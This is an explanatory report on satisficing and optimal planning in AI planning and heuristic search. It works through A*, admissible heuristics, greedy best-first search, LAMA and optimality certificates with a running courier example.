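# Satisficing and optimal planning in AI planning and heuristic search

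## The planning problem and the meanings of "satisficing"

Automated planning, or AI planning, is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs, called planners, that work out a course of action in advance. A planner takes as input a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal. It outputs a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. The same planner can route deliveries, stack blocks or sequence a robot's movements, because everything specific to the domain is in the input.

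A solvable planning task usually has many plans, and their costs can differ. Optimal planning means finding a plan and proving that no other plan has a lower cost. Planning without that proof is usually called satisficing planning. The word "satisficing" came from the study of human decisions, but its meaning changed when the planning field adopted it, and it now covers quite different aims.

### Planning tasks and plans

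Classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, assumes a single agent, a known starting point, and actions that happen one at a time with certain results. Asai (2025), in *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning*, uses the common formalization, which takes its name from STRIPS, an early planning system. A task consists of four things, ⟨P, A, I, G⟩:

- P is a finite set of facts, each of them true or false. A state is a subset of P, namely the facts that hold; all the others are false.
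- A is a set of actions.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal condition, a set of facts that must hold at the end. Facts outside G may end up either way.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, taking a produces the next state by removing the facts a deletes from s and then inserting the facts a adds. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state reached by the ones before it, that ends in a state containing G. Asai compares plans by their length. More generally, each action has its own cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its action costs. C* is the cost of an optimal plan.

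The running example in this report is a courier who has to get from a depot S to a customer G through one of three stops, X, Y or Z. The two legs cost 9 and 3 through X (12 in total), 4 and 6 through Y (10), and 2 and 6 through Z (8). The planning task has five facts, one for each place the courier can be, and six actions, one for each leg. The action "drive from S to X" has the precondition "the courier is at S", makes that fact false, makes "the courier is at X" true, and costs 9. There are three plans, each two actions long, and C* is 8.

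Planning is difficult because of the number of states. With n facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ subsets of P. The courier's five facts have 32 subsets, but only five can occur, because the courier is always in exactly one place. Now suppose the roads run both ways and the courier carries thirty parcels, each addressed to one of the five places. This adds thirty facts ("parcel 1 is delivered" and so on) and thirty delivery actions to the description, which still fits on a page. Any combination of delivered and undelivered parcels can occur with the courier at any of the five places, so there are 5 × 2³⁰, or about 5.4 billion, states. Each additional parcel doubles that number. As TDDD48 Online Textbook's *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms* points out, a planner therefore cannot simply generate the whole graph of states and inspect it.

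Plans can also be exponentially long. Asai's example is the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of disks from peg to peg. Moving k disks takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take more than a million.

### Best-first search

Most of the methods in the following sections build the graph piece by piece and are designed to build as little of it as possible. *Overview of Classical Planning Algorithms* (Helmert and Röger, 2023) calls this explicit search and lists it alongside two other large families, SAT planning and symbolic search. SAT planning encodes the question "is there a plan of this length?" as a propositional formula and passes it to a general solver. Symbolic search handles whole sets of states at once in a compressed form. Explicit search needs only the initial state, a test for goal states, a function that generates the successors of a state, the action costs and, usually,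 an estimate of the remaining distance to a goal.

Best-first search is the standard way to organize the search. The planner keeps a list of states, often called the open list, which starts with only the initial state. It repeatedly takes the most promising state off the list, generates that state's successors, scores them, and adds them to the list. Taking a state off and generating its successors is one expansion, and the number of expansions is the usual machine-independent measure of search effort. The search normally ends when the planner takes a goal state off the list. A planner that doesn't need the lowest-cost plan can stop earlier, as soon as it generates a goal state. An optimal planner has to wait, because a lower-cost path to the goal may still run through another state on the list.

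Which state is "most promising" depends on three numbers. For a state s, g(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost path to s found so far, the heuristic h(s) estimates the cost from s to the goal, and f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the cost of a whole plan through s. For the courier, the heuristic values are h(S) = 5, h(X) = 1, h(Y) = 3, h(Z) = 6 and h(G) = 0.

| State | g | h | True remaining cost | f |
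|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| X | 9 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| G (by way of Z) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

After the planner expands S, the list holds X, Y and Z. Z has the lowest g, X the lowest h and Y the lowest f. Dijkstra's algorithm orders the list by g, so it expands Z next. Greedy best-first search orders it by h and expands X, while A* orders it by f and expands Y.

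A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. The courier's estimates are all admissible, as the table shows. When the heuristic is admissible, f is a lower bound on the cost of any plan that begins with the steps taken so far. For example, g(Y) is 4 and at least 3 more must follow, so no plan that starts with the drive to Y can cost less than 7. Proofs of optimality rely on such bounds. Planners that don't prove optimality often use inadmissible heuristics, which can overestimate the remaining cost but may guide the search better.

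Consistency is a stricter property. A heuristic is consistent if it is 0 at every goal state and if, for every action that leads from s to s′ at cost c, h(s) ≤ c + h(s′). The estimate therefore never falls by more than the action costs. Adding up these inequalities along any path to the goal gives h(s) ≤ the cost of that path, so every consistent heuristic is admissible. The courier's estimates are consistent: from S, 5 is no more than 9 + 1, 4 + 3 or 2 + 6, and on the last legs 1 ≤ 3, 3 ≤ 6 and 6 ≤ 6. An admissible heuristic need not be consistent. If h(S) were 8, the heuristic would still be admissible, because the true cost from S is 8, but it would not be consistent, because 8 is more than 4 + 3 on the road to Y. In that case f would drop from 8 at S to 7 at Y. With a consistent heuristic f never drops along a path, so A* never has to expand the same state twice.

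### Satisficing as Simon meant it

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argued against the economists' model of rational choice, in which a person knows all the alternatives, can work out what follows from each, ranks the results on a single scale and takes the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He replaced the scale with a payoff function that has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary between them. A person who examines alternatives one after another chooses the first that reaches this level and then stops looking.

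Simon's main illustration is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. This makes $16,000 and $25,000 equally satisfactory, although any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never get to choose between the two offers, because he often has to accept or refuse one before the next arrives. In an appendix, Simon calculated the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. But to find this price, the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high acceptance price, watch what offers come in and adjust.

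The saving in computation can be very large. Simon reckoned that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looks for a "good" move rather than the "best" one can examine far fewer, and Simon needed fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions he worked through. Two positions analyzed by hand illustrate the saving more than they measure it, and he called the estimate rough.

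His comparison with linear programming, the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, is closer to planning. Finding a feasible program, which meets all the constraints, is a separate computation from finding the optimal one. If the payoff only has to exceed a given amount, that requirement becomes one more constraint, and finding a good enough program becomes a feasibility problem, which can be solved without checking whether a better program exists.

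The 1955 paper uses the term "satisfactory" alternatives. The verb "satisfice" appears in a 1956 sequel, and in his Nobel lecture Simon (1978) defined satisficing as ending the search at the first alternative that meets the aspiration level and choosing it. The lecture also discusses a rival account, in which a person searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon had shown that the two accounts can be put in the same mathematical form, but he objected that the rival requires estimates of the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for full optimization. Using aspiration levels is less demanding. They rise when good alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, and in the long run the resulting choices might even equal the optimum with search costs included.

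Simon's concept covered more than early stopping. In the lecture he said that one could satisfice either by finding a satisfactory solution for a fairly realistic model of the world or by finding the optimum for a simplified one. He had used the second approach in his work on production and inventories. By assuming that all costs were quadratic, he and his colleagues got a decision rule that was easy to compute and optimal under that assumption, but at best satisfactory for a real factory. An optimal plan is likewise guaranteed to be optimal only for the facts, actions and costs in the task description.

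For the courier, an aspiration level might be a total cost of 10 or less. If the courier examines the routes in the order X, Y, Z, they reject the route through X, which costs 12, and accept the route through Y, which costs 10. They never examine the route through Z, which costs 8. If the order is reversed, they examine Z first and take the optimal route. If the level is 7, no route meets it, and the courier must accept a higher cost or look for new roads. The result depends on both the level and the order of examination, and Simon conceded that he had no theory of the order.

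### From any good option to any valid plan

*Optimal Problem-Solving Search* (Simon and Kadane, 1975) is about the order in which to examine candidates. It covers all-or-none problems, in which a candidate either solves the problem or does not, and all solutions are equally good. Its example is a search for buried treasure chests, where finding any one of them is enough. There is no better solution to look for, but the effort of the search still depends on where one digs first.

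An example with two sites illustrates the principle. Digging at site A takes 4 days and succeeds with probability 0.5. Digging at site B takes 1 day and succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of A. The expected digging time is 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 days if the digger starts at A and 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 days if the digger starts at B. B should come first, even though it is less likely to succeed, because its probability of success per day is higher (0.2 against 0.125). The word "optimal" in the paper's title thus refers to the effort spent on a satisficing search.

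Planning researchers use "satisficing" in a sense closer to the treasure hunt than to the house sale. For Helmert and Röger, any plan is acceptable in satisficing planning, though lower-cost plans are preferable, whereas optimal planning requires a plan of minimum cost. A satisficing plan only has to reach the goal, with no aspiration level for cost. All three of the courier's routes are therefore acceptable, including the one that costs 50% more than the best. A satisficing planner can stop at the first goal state it finds, while an optimal planner must first rule out every lower-cost plan. Helmert and Röger report almost no overlap between the best techniques for the two problems.

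Usage varies slightly even within planning. Asai applies "satisficing" to plans as well as planners, using it for any plan that is not optimal. A satisficing planner can still return an optimal plan by luck, but without proof that the plan is optimal.

The clause "cheaper ones preferred" led to a further split, because it requires a planner to divide its time between finding a plan and improving it. Researchers who cared only about speed came to treat finding a plan as a separate setting, which they call agile, and the International Planning Competition had a track for it by 2014. In Asai's definitions, an agile planner ignores plan quality completely, while a satisficing planner still tries to find a shorter plan.

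Satisficing and agile planning call for different programs. When a search finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already reached, it can go back and correct everything it built on the old path. Asai leaves this step out of his agile planner, reasoning that it may help satisficing search but generally slows agile search. He also sets the cost of every action to 1, so the courier's three routes, each two actions long, are equally good.

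### Seven aims of search

The terms "satisficing" and "agile" still leave several distinct aims without names. Wheeler Ruml of the University of New Hampshire sorts these aims by what the search is meant to minimize and what the user fixes beforehand. The table follows his *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, with the courier example added. In the table, w is a factor of at least 1 and C is an absolute limit on plan cost.

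| Aim | Minimized | Fixed in advance | For the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Plan cost | Nothing | Only the route through Z |
| Greedy | Solving time | Nothing | Any route |
| Bounded-suboptimal | Solving time | Plan cost at most w × C* | With w = 1.25, the route through Y or Z |
| Bounded-cost | Solving time | Plan cost at most C | With C = 10, the route through Y or Z |
| Contract | Plan cost | A known deadline | The cheapest route found by the deadline |
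| Anytime | Plan cost, step by step towards C* | No deadline known | Any route at first, later a cheaper one |
| Utility-based | A weighted sum of plan cost and time | The weights | The route through X, if finding Z would cost more than the 4 units it saves |

Ruml's list has three more entries. Tunable search trades solution cost against search time without guarantees. Situated search minimizes the time until the agent reaches the goal, including planning time. Real-time search must return the next action within a fixed time.

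The rows for bounded-suboptimal and bounded-cost search agree in the table only because C* is known to be 8 and 1.25 × 8 is 10. In practice, C* is unknown when the search begins, so a planner given a factor has to work out its cost limit during the search, whereas a planner given a budget already has one. Every solvable task has a plan within any factor w, but a budget can be too low. With C = 7, for example, the courier has no acceptable route.

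Simon's aspiration level is an absolute limit of this kind, so bounded-cost search is the closest match in planning to what he called satisficing. The table has no row for satisficing as planning researchers use the term. A satisficing planner does greedy search until it finds its first plan. If it then looks for lower-cost plans, it is doing anytime search, or contract search if the deadline is known in advance.

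## The case for proving a plan optimal

The proof that no cheaper plan exists takes extra computation, often a great deal of it.

### What the guarantee is worth

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner. Its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no plan. Anyone can check that a plan is correct by stepping through its actions. The guarantee of lowest cost is harder to check because it concerns every plan the planner did not return. Once it is proved, more computing time cannot improve the plan, and if the courier's budget is less than 8, no other route will fit it.

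The optimal cost is also useful for evaluating other planners. The International Planning Competition 2023 scored each satisficing plan by the ratio C*/C, where C is the plan's cost. The courier's route through Y would score 8/10 = 0.8. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, obtained their reference plans "by many different means", and wherever a reference plan is not optimal, the score is too high. Organizers have done more to establish the optimum for the optimal track, which dates from 2004. According to Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, the organizers computed minimum-cost plans in advance, using domain-specific solvers and generous resource limits, or proved lower bounds on paper.

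A third reason is that the planner searches once, but the savings recur every time someone executes the plan. Over 250 trips, the courier spends 2,000 on the route through Z and 2,500 on the route through Y, so even a long computation may be worthwhile. Another example is a domain from the 2023 competition, the mapping of quantum circuits onto physical hardware, where one layout can serve every run of a circuit. A satisficing planner might also have found the better plan, but the proof shows that no other plan would save more.

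### How A* finds and proves the optimum

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* in 1968. It grew out of work at the Stanford Research Institute on Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions. Nilsson had proposed guiding the search by h alone, Raphael suggested the sum g + h, and Hart contributed the concepts of admissibility and consistency. The algorithm is best-first search with the open list ordered by f, and it stops only when it takes a goal state off the list. Whenever it finds a path with a lower g to a known state, it records that path and, if it has already expanded the state, returns the state to the list. If the list becomes empty, the task has no plan.

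On the courier's task, A* takes four states off the list.

| State taken off | f | Result | Open list afterwards, with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | Paths to X (cost 9), Y (4) and Z (2) | Y 7, Z 8, X 10 |
| Y | 7 | A path to G of cost 10 | Z 8, X 10, G 10 |
| Z | 8 | A path to G of cost 8, which replaces the first | G 8, X 10 |
| G | 8 | A* returns the route through Z | X 10 |

After expanding Y, the planner has a complete plan of cost 10. It cannot return that plan yet, because Z is on the list with f = 8 and may lead to a plan of lower cost. It never needs to expand X, since every plan through X costs at least 10.

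The same reasoning proves that A* returns an optimal plan whenever h is admissible and no action has a negative cost. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₖ be the states along an optimal plan, and let g*(s) be the true lowest cost of reaching s. At any moment before A* stops, let sⱼ be the earliest of these states that A* has not yet expanded with g(sⱼ) = g*(sⱼ). If j is 0, this is the initial state, which starts out on the list with g = 0. If j is larger, A* has already expanded the preceding state at its lowest cost, and that expansion revealed a path to sⱼ of cost g*(sⱼ). Either way, sⱼ is on the open list with its correct g. Since h never overestimates,

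f(sⱼ) = g*(sⱼ) + h(sⱼ) ≤ g*(sⱼ) + (true remaining cost from sⱼ) = C*.

Now suppose that the list also contains a goal state with a path of cost C greater than C*. Its f is at least C and therefore higher than f(sⱼ), so A* takes sⱼ off the list first. A* therefore never returns a plan that costs more than C*. If the task is solvable, A* does return a plan, because there are finitely many states and a state goes back on the list only when the search finds a cheaper path to it.

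### The states A* has to expand

The optimal goal state has f = C*, so it leaves the list only after every state with a lower f. A* must therefore expand every state that it can reach along a path on which f stays below C*. If h is consistent, f never drops along a path, so A* must expand every reachable state s with g*(s) + h(s) < C*. For the courier, these are S, with f = 5, and Y, with f = 7. A* stops before it expands any state with f above C*. How many states with f equal to C* it expands depends on how it breaks ties.

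A better search order would not avoid this work. Suppose another algorithm has the same consistent heuristic, learns about roads only by expanding states, and returns the route through Z without expanding Y. It cannot rule out a road of cost 3 from Y to G, which would make a plan of cost 7. It would have to expand Y to discover that the road costs 6. The same argument applies to any state s with f(s) below C*. Adding an action from s to the goal at cost h(s) would keep the heuristic consistent and create a plan that costs less than C*, and an algorithm that never expands s could not tell whether that action exists.

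The 1968 paper already had a theorem of this kind for consistent heuristics. A later correction dropped the consistency requirement, but in 1985 Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl showed that it was needed. With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A* can expand arbitrarily many more states than a rival algorithm that also guarantees optimal plans.

A planner can still reduce the work by raising h, so that fewer states fall below C*. It can also use facts about the task that h does not capture, for example that two actions lead to the same state in either order.

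### Admissible estimates from the task description

On a road map, a programmer can supply the straight-line distance as h. A general planner receives tasks its programmer has never seen, so it has to compute h from each task's facts and actions. It usually does this by simplifying the task so that every real plan still works and costs no more than before. The optimal cost of the simplified task is then an admissible estimate.

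One simplification, the delete relaxation, ignores action effects that make facts false. Suppose a courier at S must serve two customers, E and W. Crossing the bridge from S to a junction B costs 4, driving from B to either customer costs 3, and all roads run both ways. The optimal plan costs 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13, because the courier must drive back to B between customers. In the relaxation, "the courier is at B" remains true after the courier leaves, so the drive back is unnecessary and the cost is 10.

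This value, called h⁺, is NP-hard to compute in general. In *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice*, Betz and Helmert proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce an admissible estimate that is always at least some fixed fraction of h⁺. Bounds that are faster to compute can be much weaker. The heuristic hmax counts only the single goal fact that is hardest to reach, which gives 7 here. To measure the loss, Betz and Helmert wrote programs that compute h⁺ for particular domains. In one block-stacking task whose shortest plan has 30 steps, h⁺ was 16 at the start and hmax was 9. A* expanded 13,215 states with h⁺ and 3,840,589 with hmax. The gain varies by domain. In the largest task they solved in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, A* expanded about 10.1 million states with either heuristic.

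Landmark cuts are a practical way to get close to h⁺. A landmark in this sense is a set of actions of which every plan must use at least one. The heuristic LM-cut, which Malte Helmert and Carmel Domshlak introduced in 2009, repeatedly finds such a set, adds the lowest cost in it to the estimate, and subtracts that amount from every action in the set. On the original task with stops X, Y and Z, it proceeds like this:

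- Every plan ends with one of the last legs, which cost 3, 6 and 6. The estimate rises to 3, and the legs now cost 0, 3 and 3.
- The leg from X to G is now free, so every plan must still pay for the leg from S to X (9), from Y to G (3) or from Z to G (3). The estimate rises to 6, and these legs now cost 6, 0 and 0.
- All the last legs are free, so every plan must pay for a first leg, at 6, 4 or 2. The estimate rises to 8.

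The route through Z now has zero cost, so the procedure stops. The estimate is exact here, and it is admissible in general because the total the procedure counts for an action never exceeds that action's cost.

Abstractions simplify a task by merging states. A pattern database keeps only a chosen subset of the facts, called the pattern, and treats states that agree on those facts as one. Before the main search, the planner computes the distance to the goal from every merged state and stores the results in a table, so each later estimate takes a single lookup. In the task with the bridge, one pattern might track the courier's position and customer E, and another the courier's position and customer W. Each gives an estimate of 7.

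The planner could take the larger of the two estimates, but that ignores one of the customers. Their sum, 14, exceeds the true cost of 13 because it counts the bridge twice. Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing the cost of each action between the estimates. If each estimate includes 2 of the bridge's cost of 4 and the full 3 for the road to its own customer, each comes to 5, and their sum of 10 is admissible. In general, let the cost functions c₁ and c₂ satisfy c₁(a) + c₂(a) ≤ c(a) for every action a. An estimate admissible under c₁ is at most the c₁-cost of any plan, and the same holds for c₂, so the sum of the two estimates is at most the plan's real cost.

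The best division differs from state to state, and Seipp, Keller and Helmert (2020) say in *Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning* that finding it often takes too much computation to be practical. Their faster method handles the estimates in order. It gives each estimate only as much of every action's cost as is needed to preserve its values, and leaves the rest for later estimates. In the bridge example, the estimate for E comes first and stays at 7. This uses up the whole cost of the bridge, so the estimate for W is only 3, the cost of its own road, and the sum is again 10. In larger tasks the total can depend heavily on the order.

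### Searching sets of states at once

Symbolic search reduces the work needed to handle each state, rather than the number of states. It represents a set of states by a formula over the facts, usually stored as a binary decision diagram, a compact network of true-or-false tests. In the earlier example with thirty parcels, parcel 1 is delivered in about 2.7 billion states, but a single test describes the whole set.

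Helmert and Röger, in *Planning and Optimization*, give a breadth-first version of the algorithm. It starts with a set containing only the initial state, applies all actions to the whole set in one operation, adds the resulting states, and repeats. When the set first includes a goal state, the number of rounds is the length of a shortest plan, since any shorter plan would have reached a goal state in an earlier round. If a round adds no new states, no plan exists. For actions with different costs, the planner processes sets of states in order of g, as Dijkstra's algorithm does with single states. A bidirectional search also works backwards from the goal states until the two searches meet.

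Heuristics combine poorly with symbolic search. A symbolic version of A* has to split each set of states by h-value, and the decision diagram for a part can be larger than the diagram for the whole. *When Perfect is not Good Enough*, by Speck, Geißer and Mattmüller, showed that the increase could be exponential even when h gives the exact remaining cost of every state. The planner then takes longer even though it expands fewer states. Some of the strongest symbolic planners therefore search without a heuristic.

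### What the strongest optimal planners combine

Scorpion 2023, one of the two runners-up in the optimal track of the 2023 competition, runs A* with saturated cost partitioning. In *Scorpion 2023*, Seipp (2023) combines pattern databases with Cartesian abstractions, which start coarse and split merged states wherever a plan for the simplified task fails in the real one. Because the estimate depends on the order in which the abstractions are considered, the planner samples states, looks for a good order for each, and keeps an order if it raises the estimate for at least one of 1,000 sample states. During the search it uses the highest estimate from these orders. Scorpion also removes irrelevant actions and skips some redundant orderings of independent actions.

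The winner, Ragnarok, is a portfolio, a fixed schedule of several planners. Drexler, Gnad and colleagues (2023), in *Ragnarok*, set the time slices automatically from training runs. For tasks in the basic STRIPS form, the schedule is:

| Planner | Seconds | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DecStar, decoupled | 79 | LM-cut, with the task split into a center and components that interact only through it |
| Scorpion | 898 | A* with saturated cost partitioning |
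| SymK | 716 | Bidirectional symbolic search without a heuristic |
| DecStar, explicit | 15 | LM-cut on ordinary states |

The training procedure gave no time to Odin, the other runner-up. Like Scorpion, Odin uses A* with a form of cost partitioning, so it presumably added little to what Scorpion could solve. The procedure gave SymK a large share of the time, although SymK solved only half as many tasks as Scorpion 2023 when it competed alone.

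Other researchers have looked for better abstractions. For the same competition, Kreft, Büchner and Sievers (2023) added more kinds of abstraction to Scorpion's mixture in *CEGAR++*. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), a language model writes and revises programs that choose the abstractions for a domain. A poor choice makes the search slower but cannot make the result wrong, because every abstraction gives a lower bound. Learned heuristics that predict h directly do not guarantee a lower bound.

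### Checking the planner's proof

The theorem about A* applies to the algorithm, but a program that implements it can have bugs. Fišer and Pommerening found that some planners in the 2023 competition still had bugs. Because of the risk of such errors, Mugdan and colleagues had planners write out a certificate, a proof of optimality that a separate program can verify.

For the courier, such a proof is short. The only road onward from Y costs 6, and so does the only one from Z. A* never expanded X, so the heuristic must supply the proof that the remaining cost from X is at least 1. Every plan from S therefore costs at least 8, the minimum of 9 + 1, 4 + 6 and 2 + 6.

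On standard competition benchmarks, planners that produced certificates were on average about ten times slower than the ordinary versions. They still solved 88% of the tasks that the ordinary version solved with blind search, and 82% with hmax. The verifier confirmed 98% of the blind-search certificates and 86% of the hmax certificates. It ran out of time or memory on the rest, and found no false claims of optimality. The hmax certificates were larger because they need a separate proof for each state that A* did not expand due to its h-value.

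Dold and colleagues designed a more general format, built from linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. A certificate describes a set of state-cost pairs and proves that the set contains the initial state with cost 0, that no action within the cost limit leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal state at a cost below the claimed optimum. For A*, writing the certificate multiplies the running time by at most a constant, provided that justifying the heuristic's values also adds at most a constant factor. The Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* contains a machine-checked version of the theory, which its author produced largely with language models.

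Dold and colleagues worked out the method for pattern databases and hmax, and conjectured that it extends to other techniques. Mugdan and colleagues had said that cost partitioning, which Scorpion depends on, needs more sophisticated reasoning, but they also described a fallback that works for any planner once the optimal cost is known. It adds a cost limit just below the claimed optimum to the task and has a planner certify that the limited task has no plan. Producing that certificate can take exponentially longer than finding the plan.

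## The case for taking any valid plan

An optimal planner that runs out of time or memory before it proves a plan optimal returns no plan. A courier who has to leave at nine needs a route by then, even if the planner could find a shorter one by noon.

Optimal search can run out of memory even on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 board until they are in order. In *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, Wilt and Ruml (2011) ran A* on 100 standard starting positions with 8 GB of memory, and it ran out on 21 of them. Greedy best-first search, which accepts any plan, solved all 100 and expanded about 2,100 states on average. Its plans averaged 519 moves, compared with 74 for a slower search.

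In many domains, a plan is easy to find with a method specific to that domain. For example, one can rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that this takes at most twice as many steps as an optimal plan. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) observes that almost all the benchmark domains it examines allow a fast method of this kind in principle, although planning in general does not. A general planner doesn't know these methods, so it still has to search, but its search can exploit the same simple structure.

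### Greedy best-first search

Greedy best-first search orders the open list by h alone. On the courier's task with stops X, Y and Z, it takes three states off the list.

| State taken off | h | Result | Open list afterwards, with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | Paths to X, Y and Z | X 1, Y 3, Z 6 |
| X | 1 | A path to G of cost 12 | G 0, Y 3, Z 6 |
| G | 0 | The search returns the route through X | Y 3, Z 6 |

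The search expands two states, one fewer than A*. It returns the highest-cost route of the three because the estimate of 1 at X doesn't include the cost of 9 to reach X.

If the number of states is finite and a plan exists, greedy search finds one however poor the heuristic is, because it eventually examines every reachable state. A poor heuristic slows the search and may make the plan worse, but it cannot make the plan invalid, so the heuristic doesn't have to be admissible.

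### The FF heuristic and preferred operators

One of the most widely used heuristics in satisficing planning comes from Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF (Fast-Forward). Like h⁺, the heuristic uses the delete relaxation, but it counts the actions in a relaxed plan that is easy to find instead of looking for an optimal one.

In the bridge task, the courier starts at S and has to reach customers E and W through the junction B. FF first works forwards in layers. Layer 0 contains the facts that hold now, so the courier is at S. Layer 1 adds the facts that one more action can make true, so the courier is also at B. Layer 2 adds E and W, so all the goals are present. FF then works backwards. It picks an action that reaches E and one that reaches W. Both require the courier to be at B, so it also picks the crossing from S. The relaxed plan has three actions, so h(S) = 3. The real plan has one more,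 the drive back to B.

Relaxed actions never undo each other's effects, so FF never has to backtrack as it works backwards from the goals. Hoffmann and Nebel used this to prove that the procedure takes polynomial time. The relaxed plan need not be the shortest one, so the estimate can be too high, and FF's heuristic is not admissible. The estimate does account for actions that serve several goals at once. HSP, an earlier planner, estimated each goal separately and added the results. In a small task where two goals depended on the same action, HSP counted that action twice and estimated four steps, while FF gave the correct figure of three.

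Planners that consider action costs can add up the costs of the actions in the relaxed plan instead of counting them. In the bridge example this gives 10, the same as h⁺.

The relaxed plan also suggests which actions to try first. If ten roads lead out of S and the relaxed plan begins with the bridge, the bridge is probably worth trying first. Planning researchers call such actions preferred operators, or helpful actions in FF. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) lists giving priority to these actions as one reason FF performs well. FF tries only these actions at first, which is risky because the relaxation may have hidden the need for some other action. If the restricted search fails, FF starts again with a complete search.

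### How LAMA combines its heuristics

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes LAMA, a satisficing planner that first runs a greedy best-first search for any plan, then searches for lower-cost ones. It combines a version of the FF heuristic with a heuristic based on landmarks.

In LAMA, a landmark is a condition that every plan must make true at some point, whereas LM-cut uses sets of actions. In the bridge example, "the courier is at B" is a landmark because the courier must go through B to reach the customers, and each of the two goals is also a landmark. LAMA estimates the remaining distance by counting the landmarks it still has to reach, which gives 3 at the start. The count depends on the path to a state as well as on the state itself, so Richter and Westphal call it a pseudo-heuristic.

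A planner with two heuristics could add their values together, but then a large error in one would spoil the sum. LAMA keeps a separate open list for each and takes states from the lists in turn, so the search can still make progress when one heuristic is misleading. Each heuristic also has a list reserved for states that the search reaches through preferred operators, which makes four lists in all. One step of the search goes like this:

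- LAMA takes a state from the list with the highest priority and lowers that list's priority by 1. If nothing else changes the priorities, the four lists take turns.
- It computes the FF estimate and the landmark count for this state, along with the preferred operators.
- It puts all successors on the two regular lists, and those reached by a preferred operator on the two preferred lists as well.
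- If either heuristic has reached a new low, LAMA raises the priority of the preferred lists by 1,000, so for a long stretch it takes states only from them.

The successors go on the lists with their parent's values, and LAMA computes their own only when it takes them off. This saves a lot of computation when the search generates many more states than it expands. But all the successors of a state then have the same values on the regular lists, so LAMA needs the preferred operators to tell them apart. Richter and Westphal found that increases between 100 and 50,000 worked about equally well.

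In tests of how much the landmarks contribute, adding them to the FF heuristic improved performance moderately when all actions cost the same. When costs differed, landmarks increased coverage substantially, partly because the FF heuristic had become worse. The version of the FF heuristic that added up action costs did significantly worse than the version that counted steps.

### Local minima and novelty

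The simplest way to use a heuristic h is hill climbing, which moves from the current state to a successor with a lower h and never backtracks. It fails when no successor has a lower h. The search is then on a plateau if some successors have the same h, or in a local minimum if they all have a higher h.

The FF heuristic has a plateau in the bridge task. Its estimate is 2 when the courier is at B and both customers are waiting. The estimate is still 2 after the courier serves E, because the relaxed plan now has to include the drive back to B.

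*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) gives a block-stacking example of a local minimum. Block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block, so the initial estimate is 4. If the robot arm picks up block 3, the heuristic subtracts 1 for the completed action but adds 2 because block 1 is still in the way, which raises the estimate to 5. Picking up block 1 instead also raises it to 5, even though both moves are sensible.

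*The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains how FF's own search, enforced hill-climbing, deals with plateaus and local minima. It runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a strictly lower h, however many steps away, and moves there. Greedy best-first search can always return to another state on its list, but it first has to expand every state with a lower h than the one that leads out, and a large task can have millions of these.

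Novelty search helps the planner leave such a region early by favoring states that contain something new. The novelty of a state is the size of the smallest combination of facts that is true in it and was not true in any earlier state with the same heuristic values. Suppose the search has reached a state with the courier at E and parcel 1 delivered, and another with the courier at W and parcel 2 delivered. A state with the courier at W and parcel 1 delivered has novelty 2, because each fact has appeared before but the pair has not. A state where parcel 3 has been delivered for the first time has novelty 1, so it comes first. Planners usually stop at pairs because a table of larger combinations would take too much memory.

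Asai compared planners of this kind on tasks from the 2018 and 2023 competitions. In 5 minutes, LAMA's first search solved 177 tasks, a search ordered first by novelty and then by the heuristics solved 164, and NOLAN, which adds a novelty list to LAMA's four, solved 177. In 30 minutes, LAMA's first search solved 204, the novelty-first search 208, and NOLAN 219. Novelty thus helped mainly on tasks that take longer, where a greedy search has more time to get stuck.

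### Counting steps instead of cost

Richter and Westphal found that in some domains a search that ignored cost solved far more tasks than one guided by cost. The courier's planner above searched on cost, which seems natural for a planner that prefers low-cost plans.

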